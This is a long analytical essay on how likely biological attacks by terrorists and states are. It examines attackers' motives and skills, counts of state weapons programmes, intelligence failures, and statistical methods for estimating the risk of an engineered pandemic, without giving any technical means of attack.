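Some people, however, do not see indiscriminate killing as a drawback. They include apocalyptic cults and the most extreme environmentalists and antinatalists, who believe it is wrong to bring new people into existence. In the early 1970s, a small Chicago group called RISE planned to kill most of humanity with disease and repopulate the Earth with its own members. The plan failed, but the prospect of so many deaths can't have deterred them. Lone actors may be less constrained than groups by the fear of killing indiscriminately, because they have no followers to lose. Righetti also cites evidence of online communities that discuss using pathogens and accept the collateral damage.

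Both sides of the debate over whether terrorists prefer familiar methods cite the attacks of 11 September 2001. Al-Qaida's leaders at first doubted the plan to use several aircraft at once because of its scale and complexity, which suggests that terrorists do prefer the familiar, but their decision to go ahead suggests that they can set that preference aside. An attacker might even choose a pathogen because nobody has used one successfully, since novelty attracts media coverage.

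Rose Hadshar, whose database of cases Righetti uses, looked for past plotters with a science degree who might have chosen an epidemic agent if they could, and found about two. Righetti treats that as two in 30 years. The figure rests on a guess about what people would have done in different circumstances, and it includes only plotters who became publicly known. Still, this group is clearly much smaller than the group of people who send ricin through the post.

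### Did COVID-19 raise interest?

Many specialists expected the COVID-19 pandemic to interest attackers in biological weapons by showing what a virus could do. WaterISAC's *COVID-19 Has Shown the U.S. Is Vulnerable to Biological Terrorism, Experts Say* (2020), a May notice from a security network for American water utilities, relays former officials' warning that the pandemic could act as a "neon light" for terrorist groups. According to the Schar School's *Sample Class* (2020), published that July by a policy school at George Mason University, few people in the biodefence industry doubted that the crisis was inspiring new interest in making biological weapons.

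The public record shows no surge in biological attacks. Binder's data include no attack with a living pathogen from the start of the pandemic to mid-2024, and all the CBRN attacks in the data since 2021 took place in Ukraine and Russia. Some people tried to spread the coronavirus during the pandemic, but their attempts appear to have been small and opportunistic.

Attack counts are a poor measure of interest, because a person can be fascinated by a weapon for years without doing anything that makes the news. The latest counts may also still rise. But the former officials were warning about attacks, and four years without a visible increase is evidence against a large, rapid effect.

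The pandemic may also have discouraged some potential attackers from using contagious weapons and encouraged others. The virus killed people of every religion and nationality, so a group that claims to defend one community could see that a contagious weapon would reach its own side. The same facts could encourage someone who wants to destroy civilisation. Such people are rare, and one might act on the example decades from now, so the quiet years since 2020 are weaker evidence about them than about ordinary terrorist groups.

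### Could they do it?

The dispute over capability is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues and that written instructions don't fully convey. The best-known argument that it holds back weapons programmes is in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. If the important skills pass between people who work side by side, an organisation can't simply buy or download them. It has to keep a team together, let its members share what they learn and give them time to make mistakes. Secrecy makes this harder, because a covert programme splits up its staff, limits what they may tell one another and can't easily ask outsiders for help.

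Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security policy, argues that American threat analysts have paid too much attention to the spread of materials, equipment and published methods, and too little to the people and working relationships needed to use them. Analysts who treat a published method as a usable capability will overestimate the threat.

James Revill and Catherine Jefferson also examined tacit knowledge in a 2014 article. One of their examples, which Righetti quotes, is a basic laboratory technique that takes weeks to learn properly. But they write that the ease with which individuals can synthesise life "remains contested".

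Aum Shinrikyo fits the argument well because it had money and graduates but no experienced weapons team, and its members worked in secret under a leader they could hardly contradict. The letters also fit, if the FBI is right, because the suspect had learned his skills over decades in an open, legal workplace. But the theory that skill matters will fit almost any case in which skilled people succeed and unskilled people fail. The three cases don't show how much skill is enough, or how long a newcomer needs to acquire it.

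Critics of the tacit-knowledge argument reply that many of its case studies date from the 1980s and 1990s. Since then, suppliers have turned some skilled procedures into simple products, scientists have published simpler methods, and beginners have far more courses and demonstrations to learn from. The argument may therefore be much weaker now. There is separate evidence on whether AI models further reduce the need for tacit knowledge.

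Righetti's interviewees disagreed strongly. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to work with a known pathogen outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. Both sides drew on personal experience. The sceptics cited new students who need months to carry out established procedures, even under supervision. The other side said that people vary widely, and that some newcomers may need years while others learn quickly.

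That variation matters because the danger comes from the most able attackers rather than the average one. If only one novice in 1,000 could manage the work, a population of 20 million novices would contain 20,000 who could. Stories about typical students therefore can't settle whether the tacit-knowledge argument is right. This doesn't defeat the argument, since hardly any of the 20,000 would want to start an epidemic.

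The reply is also stronger on manual skill than on organisation. A simpler laboratory procedure doesn't make a secretive group better at sharing information or admitting mistakes to its leader. Someone working alone avoids those problems but has to do all the work without colleagues to ask. Righetti judges that recreating a known virus is difficult but not insurmountable for non-experts. That is a reasonable reading of a divided field, though these "non-experts" range from biology graduates to people who have never been in a laboratory.

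### Giving up and getting caught

Skill takes time to acquire, and most plotters don't seem to be patient. Hadshar estimated from public reports how long people had spent on past bomb plots, biological plots and related crimes. Depending on the set of cases, 46–58% kept going for at least three months, but only 5–45% lasted a year. These estimates are subjective and rest on incomplete accounts, and the cases include few serious biological projects. Still, they suggest that a barrier can work without being impossible to overcome. If a task takes a year to learn and a bomb takes weeks to build, many people will give up or build the bomb instead.

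Some plotters are caught before they attack, often because they talk. In one study of lone-actor terrorists that Righetti cites, 26% revealed specific intentions about their attacks, and in another, 76% gave away something about their plans or beliefs. Interviewees also told him that lone actors tend to be incompetent and make operational mistakes.

Even so, lone actors avoid arrest for much longer than groups. Another study Righetti cites found an average of 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with 370 for terrorist groups. It isn't clear how much of that time they spent doing anything illegal, and few of them had any interest in biology. But the gap suggests a trade-off we would expect from the tacit-knowledge argument, in which working alone makes a person harder to find but leaves them with nobody to learn from. Insiders largely avoid this trade-off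 because they learned their skills at work, before there was any plot to discover.

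## How often do states build and use biological weapons?

Unlike most terrorists, states have experienced scientists, legal cover and decades to work. Even so, most states that set up a biological weapons programme never obtained an effective weapon, and only one has used such weapons on a large scale. A "rate" for states can therefore mean how often they start programmes, obtain effective weapons or use them.

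Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count about two dozen countries that have organised a biological weapons programme since 1900. Carus also compiled the catalogue of twentieth-century biocrimes and terrorism. The first three rows of this table use their counts, and the last uses Millett and Snyder-Beattie's. The rates come from simple division.

| Measure | Count | Rate per year |
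| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries starting a programme | About 24, 1900–2025 | 0.19 |
| Countries known to have developed the means for large-scale attacks | 2 (the Soviet Union and the United States) | 0.016 |
| Countries using biological weapons on a large scale | 1 (Japan, against China in the Second World War) | 0.008 |
| Known or possible uses of any size | 18, 1915–2000 | 0.21 |

By these counts, countries start programmes about 24 times as often as they use the weapons on a large scale. The last rate in the table is much higher than the two above it because a country can carry out many small attacks but is counted only once in each of the other rows.

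Japan made the only large-scale biological attacks, but it was not one of the two countries with the most capable weapons, and neither of those two is known to have used theirs on a large scale. This history doesn't fit a model that treats the first three rows as steps and multiplies the chance of starting a programme by the chance of getting a good weapon and then by the chance of using it.

Whether a weapon is usable also depends on its purpose. According to Cross and Carus, most programmes since the Second World War belonged to intelligence and security services that wanted to assassinate people. A service that wants to kill one dissident needs far less than an army does, so many more than two countries probably had a weapon usable for their purposes, though nobody has a reliable count.

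### Two counts of programmes

Millett and Snyder-Beattie take their list of programmes from two historical reviews, one ending in 1945 and the other covering the years after. They describe seven programmes before 1945 and "a further 9" afterwards. Five countries appear in both reviews, so the 16 entries cover 11 countries.

| Country | Dates of programme | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | 1920–1992 | 72 |
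| Canada | 1925–1969 | 44 |
| France | 1921–1926, 1935–1940, 1947–1972 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 1925–1957 | 32 |
| United States | 1942–1969 | 27 |
| Iraq | 1974–1990 | 16 |
| Poland | 1945–1960 (end date uncertain) | 15 |
| Japan | 1931–1945 | 14 |
| South Africa | 1981–1994 | 13 |
| Hungary | 1938–1944 | 6 |
| Germany | 1915–1918 | 3 |

This is less than half of Cross and Carus's total, and the two counts differ most for the late 1970s. Cross and Carus say the number of active programmes peaked then, at ten. The table lists two for those years, the Soviet Union's and Iraq's. Adding China, North Korea and Rhodesia, which the table omits, would bring the total to five. Cross and Carus rely partly on unpublished research, so the other five are hard to check. Even the dates of well-known cases are unsettled. For example, Cross and Carus place the start of Poland's programme in the 1930s, not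 in 1945.

They also describe almost all programmes as small and short-lived, most with fewer than 100 staff. The Soviet programme was the exception, with tens of thousands of employees. "Short-lived" describes the programmes in the table poorly, since five of them lasted more than 25 years. But historians know most about the large programmes, and the dozen or so missing countries may well have had smaller and briefer ones.

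Both counts suggest that a rate averaged over the whole period is too high for today. The newest programme in the table began in 1981, and Cross and Carus mention no later one.

### Is the yearly chance of biological warfare really 10%?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie reached this figure by halving the rate of 18 known or possible uses in 85 years. Some of their reasons for halving it are stronger than others.

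Their best reason is that many of the uses took place during wars between great powers. If, for illustration, 11 of the 18 uses fell within the 11 calendar years of world war since 1915 (the true split may be different), the rate would be one use a year in wartime and 7 in 74 years, or 0.095 a year, the rest of the time. The chance of at least one use would then be 63% in a year of world war and 9% in any other year. On these assumptions, 10% is a fair estimate for a year in which a great-power war is very unlikely. If the chance of such a war were 5%, the overall chance of biological warfare would be about 12%, but that average would be too low once a war had started.

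Millett and Snyder-Beattie also point out that most of the uses came before the Biological Weapons Convention. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the Convention reduced use, because 60 of the 85 years came before it took effect in 1975. At a steady rate, about 13 of the 18 uses would have fallen in those 60 years anyway. It matters more that the countries responsible have mostly given up their programmes.

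A rate per programme allows for that. The programmes in the table ran for 277 years in total, so 18 uses come to about one for every 15 years that a programme existed. If two programmes exist today, as the US government asserts, the chance of a use in a given year would be about 12%. This is close to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate but probably too high. Including the missing programmes could easily double the 277 years, which would halve the rate unless it also added many uses.

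The 18 cases include merely possible uses, and some of the evidence is doubtful. To estimate how many people an attack might harm, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use two disease outbreaks that some people have alleged were unnatural. One was an anthrax release that killed at least 66 people. This was probably the 1979 leak from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, which was an accident and so is weak evidence of how states use weapons. The other outbreak made more than 17,000 people ill. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use that figure to help set their range for "disasters", which they define by deaths, although many of the 17,000 may have survived.

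They give a 1% yearly chance to disasters, which kill thousands to tens of thousands of people. The 10% applies to smaller "events", which kill tens to thousands. But some past uses killed far fewer. Germany targeted animals in the First World War, and an assassination usually kills one person. If the 18 include cases like these, 10% is too high for an attack that kills dozens.

The 1% figure and the 0.8% in the first table both depend heavily on Japan's attacks in China, one of which caused an outbreak with an estimated 30,000 deaths. Their similarity therefore adds little support for the 1%. With a single case in 125 years, the 95% interval for the annual rate runs from 0.02% to 4.5%.

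The years since 2000 offer a partial test. Cross and Carus report no known use of a biological weapon, by a state or anyone else, since the 2001 anthrax letters. This overlooks the toxin attacks in Binder's data, but those were by individuals. If the yearly chance of use by a state were 20%, the probability of 24 years without such use would be 0.8^24, or about 0.5%. At 10% it would be 8%, and at 5% it would be 29%. This record is therefore strong evidence against the 20% estimate and weaker evidence against 10%.

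The comparison isn't quite fair, because it counts only known uses since 2001 but both known and possible uses before then. Covert uses tend to become public only years later, when someone involved talks. A researcher writing in 2050 may well list a few uses between 2001 and today that we don't yet know about, though probably not large ones.

### Why intelligence is wrong in both directions

Estimates of how many states have programmes depend on intelligence agencies, whose record on this subject is poor. During the Second World War, the Allies thought Germany's biological weapons were more advanced than they were and had little idea how large Japan's programme was. Because they overestimated one enemy and underestimated the other, adjusting every estimate up or down by the same amount would not help.

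The worst underestimate was of the Soviet programme. In January 1984 the US government publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but it did not realise how large the programme was. Western governments learned much more after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Cross and Carus report that a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the underestimate the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

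In Iraq the agencies made the opposite mistake and overestimated the programme. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq's biological weapons programme was active, and that most parts of it were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. Much of the case rested on an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted making up his story. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no biological weapons and no active programme.

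Analysts had reason to suspect Iraq, which had run a biological weapons programme until about 1990 and denied this to United Nations inspectors until 1995. By 2002, many analysts took further denials as a sign of further concealment. Cross and Carus describe this error in general terms: agencies with evidence that a government once wanted these weapons often assume without checking that it still does.

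Both kinds of mistake happen because biological weapons programmes leave little visible evidence. Research for a biological weapon looks almost the same as ordinary medical research, whereas a nuclear test is unmistakable. Countries rarely keep stockpiles, and large programmes have tended to depend on factories that could produce weapons when needed. A small programme might have no special buildings or military units. An agency therefore has to rely on what it already believes about the country.

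False alarms would be common even if the evidence were much better, because so few countries have programmes. Suppose four of 190 countries have one, and an agency's methods detect 90% of real programmes and wrongly flag 5% of innocent countries. The agency would expect to flag 3.6 guilty countries and 9.3 innocent ones, so only about 28% of its suspects would be guilty. In practice, agencies also use what they know about each government's history and aims, which helps them rule out most of the innocent countries but also misled them about Iraq.

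Cross and Carus say intelligence methods are largely incapable of detecting small covert programmes, but they also cite today's low number of programmes as evidence that states have lost interest. The count of ten programmes at the peak in the late 1970s draws on decades of later disclosures. Today's count lacks such disclosures, so part of the apparent decline may disappear as more evidence comes out. The whole decline is unlikely to disappear, because the Rhodesian and Iraqi programmes, both active in the late 1970s, had ended by the 1990s.

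### What the US government says about four countries

The most detailed public accusations come from the U.S. State Department (2025), whose April report on arms control covers 2024. The report defines a biological warfare programme as an effort, approved by a country's leadership, to acquire, develop, produce or keep agents for use as a weapon. The declarations in the table are yearly reports that members of the Convention are politically, but not legally, bound to exchange.

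| Country | The US finding | What the country has declared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Maintains an offensive programme and is violating the Convention | "Nothing new to declare" each year about its biodefence research; no mention of its defence ministry's sites |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is violating the Convention | Nothing relevant to report in 1990, and no declaration since |
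| Iran | Hasn't abandoned its intention to research and develop agents for offensive purposes | Incomplete declarations in 2016 and 2021; earlier ones said it had only carried out some defensive studies |
| China | Has done research that raises concerns, and may not have eliminated its past programme | A declaration every year since 1989, none of which mentions an offensive programme |

The State Department says without qualification that Russia and North Korea have biological weapons programmes. It made the same finding about Russia in the 2021 edition of its report, which a bill in the U.S. Congress quotes. The department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and can now produce and use biological weapons for a range of military purposes.

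The report says Iran could turn legitimate research to weapons if its leaders demanded it, but that nobody knows whether they have ordered that this option be kept open. The American definition of a programme includes leadership approval, so this is not a finding that Iran has one. The report predates the 2025 fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States, which may have changed what Iran's leaders want.

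The claim about China's current activities is even weaker. The State Department is confident that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. For 2024, it reports only research on toxins and biotechnology that could have military applications.

The biological section gives no percentages or confidence levels, so readers have to infer the government's confidence from phrases such as "assesses that" and "raises concerns". Most of the evidence is secret. The public evidence about Russia consists largely of renovations at a military virology institute, incomplete declarations and a law against revealing information about the Soviet programme. An offensive programme would explain all of this, but so might secrecy about the past and about biodefence. The 2002 estimate on Iraq was also worded firmly and turned out to be wrong, so firm wording alone should not settle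 whether Russia has an offensive programme.

Russia responds with accusations of its own. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, released material that her office said showed American funding for more than 120 laboratories, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. The head of Russia's radiological, chemical and biological defence troops called the documents further proof that Ukraine had broken the Convention, Feshchuk reported for the Russian state broadcaster in *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии*. But the Convention allows research for peaceful and protective purposes, so funding a laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens doesn't show that anyone there is making weapons. Cross and Carus, writing before this release, describe Russia's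 long campaign about American and Ukrainian laboratories as disinformation.

According to the American findings, two countries have biological weapons programmes and two more are under suspicion. Even if all four had programmes, the total would be well below the late-1970s peak.

### Why have these weapons and not use them?

Cross and Carus think states rarely use biological weapons mainly because the weapons are not much good in war. The few known attacks, apart from Japan's, achieved little or nothing. France, Britain and the United States gave up their programmes and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. Even for the Soviet programme, historians have found so little military doctrine that they doubt whether the armed forces had worked out how to use the weapons in battle.

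Leaders sometimes started biological weapons programmes without first identifying a military need, and looked for a purpose later. Influential scientists, including Frederick Banting, the Canadian who had helped to discover insulin, argued for several of the programmes. Cross and Carus say these advocates could see that biological weapons were possible in theory but had only vague ideas about how an army would use them. If programmes can begin this way, the existence of one is fairly weak evidence that a government intends to use the weapons. This helps to explain the gap between how often states start programmes and how often they use the weapons.

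Another restraint is fear of retaliation, especially from an enemy with nuclear weapons. An attacker also risks a contagious disease spreading back to its own population, as the COVID-19 pandemic made clear.

The role of the norm against these weapons is more controversial. Some scholars argue that a taboo explains why so few states want them. Cross and Carus disagree, arguing that states were happy to ban biological weapons because they saw little use for them. They add that challenges to the norm have increased in recent years without any visible rise in the number of programmes.

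Cross and Carus rely mainly on the fact that states haven't used biological weapons to infer that the weapons are not useful. This is a weak point in their case, because the taboo or the fear of retaliation would produce the same record. They also accept that governments hide their programmes for fear of the political damage from exposure, so the norm must have some force. The Soviet Union committed tens of thousands of people to its programme, which is also hard to reconcile with the view that states see no value in these weapons, although Cross and Carus attribute this largely to internal politics and the perception of threats.

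If states hold back from biological weapons mainly because the weapons work badly, better biotechnology could remove that restraint, whereas a strong taboo might survive it. Cross and Carus argue that recent scientific advances haven't yet changed the weapons' military value much, and that decisions to build them depend on politics and institutions as well as technology. That is a good argument against expecting an arms race soon, but it is less reassuring over several decades.

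A government that can plausibly deny a biological attack has less to fear from retaliation or public outrage, and Cross and Carus expect future uses to be mostly assassinations, sabotage and economic attacks that stop short of open war. Rhodesia and South Africa both used biological agents against guerrilla groups, and such uses usually went undetected. This is one reason *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution, or identifying who carried out an attack, as a form of deterrence. Better attribution would do most to deter small attacks, because a government considering a contagious pathogen already has to worry that the disease could reach its own people, even if it can deny responsibility.

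A great-power war could weaken several restraints at once. A government that is losing may care less about its reputation, and one that already expects a nuclear attack has less to fear from retaliation. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that such a war, or the collapse of the Convention, could create incentives to build far more dangerous weapons as a deterrent. Cross and Carus doubt that biological weapons can deter anyone, because a government would have to announce that it had them and so admit to violating the Convention. Their objection is strong while the Convention holds, but would be much weaker if the Convention collapsed.

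The number of armed conflicts between states rose from three in 2024 to six in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute. Most of these are much smaller than a world war, so the wartime rate in the earlier example would be far too high for them. The war in Ukraine is a better test, because the United States believes that Russia has a capable biological weapons programme. Cross and Carus, writing more than three years after the full-scale invasion, knew of no biological attack there. This is modest evidence that even a state with biological weapons sees little reason to use them in a major war, although Russia has not faced defeat on its own territory.

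The US Army nevertheless wants to be able to fight and win in a "bio-contested environment" by 2035, the defence journalist Patrick Tucker (2026) reports in *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it*. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, complain that discussion of unconventional weapons has become fantastical and that nightmare scenarios now distort policy. An army can sensibly prepare for an attack it thinks unlikely, since training and equipment take years and a war could start much sooner. Its plans are therefore not evidence that an attack is likely.

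## What can past frequencies say about an attack that has never happened?

As far as anyone knows, nobody has ever deliberately started an epidemic with an engineered pathogen. The base rate of such attacks is therefore zero, but almost everyone thinks the true probability is higher. Smaller biological attacks have a measurable rate, but it is unclear how much we can infer from it about the probability of a catastrophe.

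People who favour low estimates usually reason like this:

1. Vivid scenarios make people overestimate the danger.
2. Past frequencies correct for that, because they depend on what attackers did and not on what someone can imagine.
3. The conditions that kept attacks rare are still in place.
4. Anyone who predicts a sharp break with the past therefore has to prove it.

This is a sensible way to think about ricin letters. For an unprecedented catastrophe, every step is open to a serious objection.

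### The pull of a vivid scenario

In 2008, a US commission judged that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not within five years. *Predicting Alarmism*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes the commission. The commissioners wrote more than 100 pages but explained the forecast only by saying that they had talked to many experts. No biological attack with mass casualties followed.

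The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 by 2100. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) objects that Ord describes the Soviet programme's thousands of scientists, huge stockpiles and fatal accidents, but not how far it fell short of a weapon that could change the outcome of a battle. Olvera suggests that such one-sided accounts are common because the people who know most about the practical obstacles work in laboratories and government agencies and rarely write for the public, while the advocacy groups that do write have an incentive to dwell on the worst case.

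But people can also underestimate threats that have no precedent. *The Lucretius Problem of Biosecurity*, a Substack post by oliviahelens, borrows the Roman poet Lucretius's remark that a small river looks mighty to someone who has never seen a larger one. People tend to assume that nothing worse can happen than what already has. Few people in the 1930s would have expected that within a decade someone would build and use a bomb that could destroy a city, and few in 2000 would have expected hijackers to use airliners as missiles.

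These two examples are hand-picked, and a list of feared weapons that never arrived would be much longer. Still, they show that people can fail to imagine a threat as well as exaggerate one. An analyst who knows that both biases exist still doesn't know which way to adjust an estimate, or by how much.

### What fifty quiet years rule out

Past frequencies would settle the matter if they were precise enough. How precise they are depends on how many years of observation there have been. To find the highest yearly chance p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set the chance of N years without an event, (1 − p)^N, to 5% and solve for p:

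(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. Statisticians use this approximation, called the rule of three, to put a 95% upper bound on the yearly rate of an event that has not occurred in N years.

Genetic engineering is about fifty years old, so the absence of an engineered epidemic rules out little more than rates above roughly 3/50, or 6% a year.

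| True yearly chance | Chance of 50 years without an event | Quiet years needed to rule this rate out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.5% | 30 |
| 6% | 4.5% | 50 |
| 3% | 22% | 100 |
| 1% | 61% | 300 |
| 0.3% | 86% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 30,000 |

A yearly chance of 3% would make an engineered epidemic likely within a generation, while 0.01% would make it a once-in-10,000-years event. The chance of fifty years without one is about 22% at the higher rate and 99.5% at the lower, so such a record is unsurprising under either but favours the lower rate by a factor of about 4.6. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should now put about 82% on the lower one, which is a real update but a small one given that the rates differ 300-fold.

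Even the 6% bound favours the defenders of base rates, because it depends on all fifty years being equally informative. But very few people could have engineered a pathogen in the 1970s. If only the last ten years resemble the present, the 95% bound rises to 26%.

Fifty years without a catastrophe also does little to contradict Ord's estimate. Spread evenly over 80 years, 1 in 30 is about 0.04% a year, and at that rate there would be a 98% chance of no catastrophe in fifty years. For extinction, the record was certain to show no past cases, because an extinction would have left nobody to record it.

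An analyst who needs a single estimate rather than an upper bound has to add an assumption. One method, Laplace's rule of succession, appears in *Rare Events* (2009). JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, wrote that report after the Department of Defense asked whether anyone could anticipate catastrophic terrorist attacks. Laplace's rule adds two imaginary years to the record, one with an event and one without. For fifty quiet years this gives (0 + 1)/(50 + 2), or 1.9% a year. Another standard method, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half an event and half a non-event, which gives 0.5/51, or 1.0%. Both methods are reasonable, but the first estimate is about twice the second because, with no real events on record, the numerator comes entirely from the imaginary ones.

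Some specialists doubt that a one-off event has a usable probability. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) describes a workshop at which a speaker, Orlitsky, noted that two prominent thinkers couldn't agree on whether there was a probability of a nuclear incident in the following year. He concluded that the problem has no mathematical solution. He may be right that mathematics alone can't supply the number, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on vaccines, and any decision treats the chance as if it were above or below some level.

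### Extrapolating from small attacks to extinction

If a catastrophic attack has never happened, an analyst can use smaller attacks to estimate how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger. Seismologists do this with earthquakes, which become about ten times less frequent with each step up the Richter scale, so a long record of small earthquakes lets them estimate how often large ones occur.

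JASON thought extrapolating from small events to large ones was the most promising way to estimate the likelihood of a rare event, if three conditions are met. The model has to cover small events that are common enough to test it against. It has to link the frequency of small and large events explicitly. And the analyst needs a good reason to believe that small and large events have similar causes.

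The method has had one notable success with terrorism. It showed that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were rare, but not the freak event many people considered them. They killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest attack. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, removed them from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and fitted curves to the rest, repeatedly resampling the data and refitting the curves to allow for chance. They estimated an 11–35% chance that at least one attack of that size would have happened somewhere in the world over the period.

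JASON had earlier made a rougher calculation from similar data and got 23%. It also put the chance of another attack on that scale in the following decade at about 7%. None happened, which was the likely outcome whether the chance was 1%, 7% or 20%. This is why JASON concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of a rare event that has not yet occurred.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied the same idea to human extinction. They assumed that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least x people is x raised to a fixed negative power:

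P(X ≥ x) = x^(−k)

The smaller the exponent k, the heavier the tail. They used k = 0.5, so an attack ten times as deadly is only about three times as rare (√10 ≈ 3.2). The calculation has three steps:

1. The share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^(−0.5) = 0.000014, or about 1 in 70,000.
2. There is one attack a year, so the yearly chance of such an attack is also 0.000014.
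3. One in ten of these attacks eventually leads to extinction, which gives 0.0000014 a year, or about 1 in 700,000.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this extrapolation "naive" and offer it only as a rough guide to the order of magnitude, but it is not reliable enough even for that.

The formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person, since P(X ≥ 1) = 1. But only one of the 42 incidents used to estimate the rate of one attack a year killed anyone, so the distribution excludes the other 41. If only fatal attacks count, the rate falls from one a year to one in 43 years, and the yearly chance of extinction falls from 1 in 700,000 to about 1 in 30 million. Because the new rate is based on a single fatal attack, its 95% interval alone gives a yearly chance of extinction between about 1 in 5 million and 1 in 1.2 billion.

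Another way to test the formula is to apply it to attacks small enough to observe. If it were right, about 19 of the 42 incidents would have killed at least five people, and about four would have killed at least 100. Only one killed five people, and none killed 100. If the formula were right, the chance of seeing no attack with at least 100 deaths would have been about 1%. Because the formula overstates the number of medium-sized attacks so badly, it isn't a reliable guide to attacks millions of times larger.

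The exponent has a weak basis. It matches a fit by Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, to 19 chemical and biological attacks. They counted injuries and deaths together, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the exponent for deaths alone. The largest of the 19 was the Tokyo sarin attack, with 5,012 recorded casualties, a figure Clauset and colleagues describe as erroneously high. The average they report implies that the other 18 attacks caused about 200 casualties in total, so a chemical attack accounts for 96% of the casualties behind an estimate of how far a disease might spread. It also implies that the 19 attacks don't include the Oregon outbreak, which made 751 people ill.

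With so few attacks, the fit is also imprecise. Clauset and colleagues report a standard error of 0.2 for the exponent, and an error of that size greatly changes the estimated risk. The yearly chance of extinction would be about 1 in 8,000 with an exponent of 0.3 and about 1 in 60 million with an exponent of 0.7.

| Assumption | Yearly chance of extinction |
| --- | --- |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's original figures | 1 in 700,000 |
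| Rate of attacks with casualties from the data behind the exponent (19 in 38 years) | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Only fatal bioterrorist attacks (one in 43 years) | 1 in 30 million |
| Exponent of 0.3 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Exponent of 0.7 | 1 in 60 million |

Each row changes one assumption and keeps the guess that one in ten of the largest attacks would lead to extinction. No data support that guess either.

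The length of the extrapolation is a bigger problem than any single input. Clauset and Woodard extended their curve from attacks with about 500 deaths to one with 3,000. Even with 13,274 attacks, they couldn't tell statistically whether a power law fitted the tail better than two common alternatives. Using only 19 cases, Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolate from a largest observed attack of about 5,000 casualties to one with 5 billion deaths, a million times larger.

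Almost all of the harm their formula implies comes from that unobserved range. If no attack can kill more than 5 billion people, the formula implies an average of about 140,000 deaths per attack. If the maximum is one million, the average drops to 2,000. The bioterrorist attacks in the tally killed a total of five people in 43 years.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also run the calculation for war, where the data are better. An exponent of 0.41, taken from past wars, implies that about one war in 10,000 kills more than 5 billion people. They assume a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause deaths on that scale, and again a 10% chance that extinction follows. This gives an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 2 million. *Can a war cause human extinction?* discusses work by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who used a power law to estimate a 3 in 10,000 chance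 that a given war would kill 8 billion people. The two estimates per war are fairly close, but both extend a similar curve far beyond any war on record, so their agreement only weakly supports either one.

Vasco Grilo, who wrote that post, thinks power laws often overstate the risk of extreme events, because the true distribution eventually falls off faster. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo describes fitting 111 types of distribution to past deaths from terrorism and war, and getting astronomically low probabilities of extinction. The tail does have to end somewhere, because an attack can't kill more people than exist. But fitting more distributions doesn't add information about kinds of attack that aren't in the data, so all 111 could be wrong about a new weapon that kills in a new way.

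The overall record of terrorist attacks mixes bombings, shootings and other methods, each with its own distribution. A method that nobody has used yet contributes nothing to a curve fitted to that record, however many people it might kill. JASON makes this point about nuclear terrorism. It also applies to an engineered pandemic, so an estimate extrapolated from the curve could be far too low as well as far too high.

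### Which past cases should count?

The choice of reference class matters even more than the choice of curve. An engineered epidemic would count as a biological attack, a terrorist attack, an act of mass murder and a pandemic, and these four classes have very different historical records.

| Past cases | Deadliest example | What they are evidence about | What they leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
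| Bioterrorism since 1970 | 5 deaths (anthrax letters, 2001) | What attackers have managed with biological agents | Successful use of a contagious agent to kill |
| All terrorism | Nearly 3,000 deaths (11 September 2001) | How many people terrorists are willing and able to kill | Weapons that spread by themselves |
| US mass shootings | About 60 deaths (Las Vegas, 2017) | How many individuals want to kill strangers | The skill and patience to work with pathogens |
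| Natural pandemics | 75–200 million deaths (Black Death, 14th century) | How much harm a contagious disease can do | Anyone's intention to cause it |

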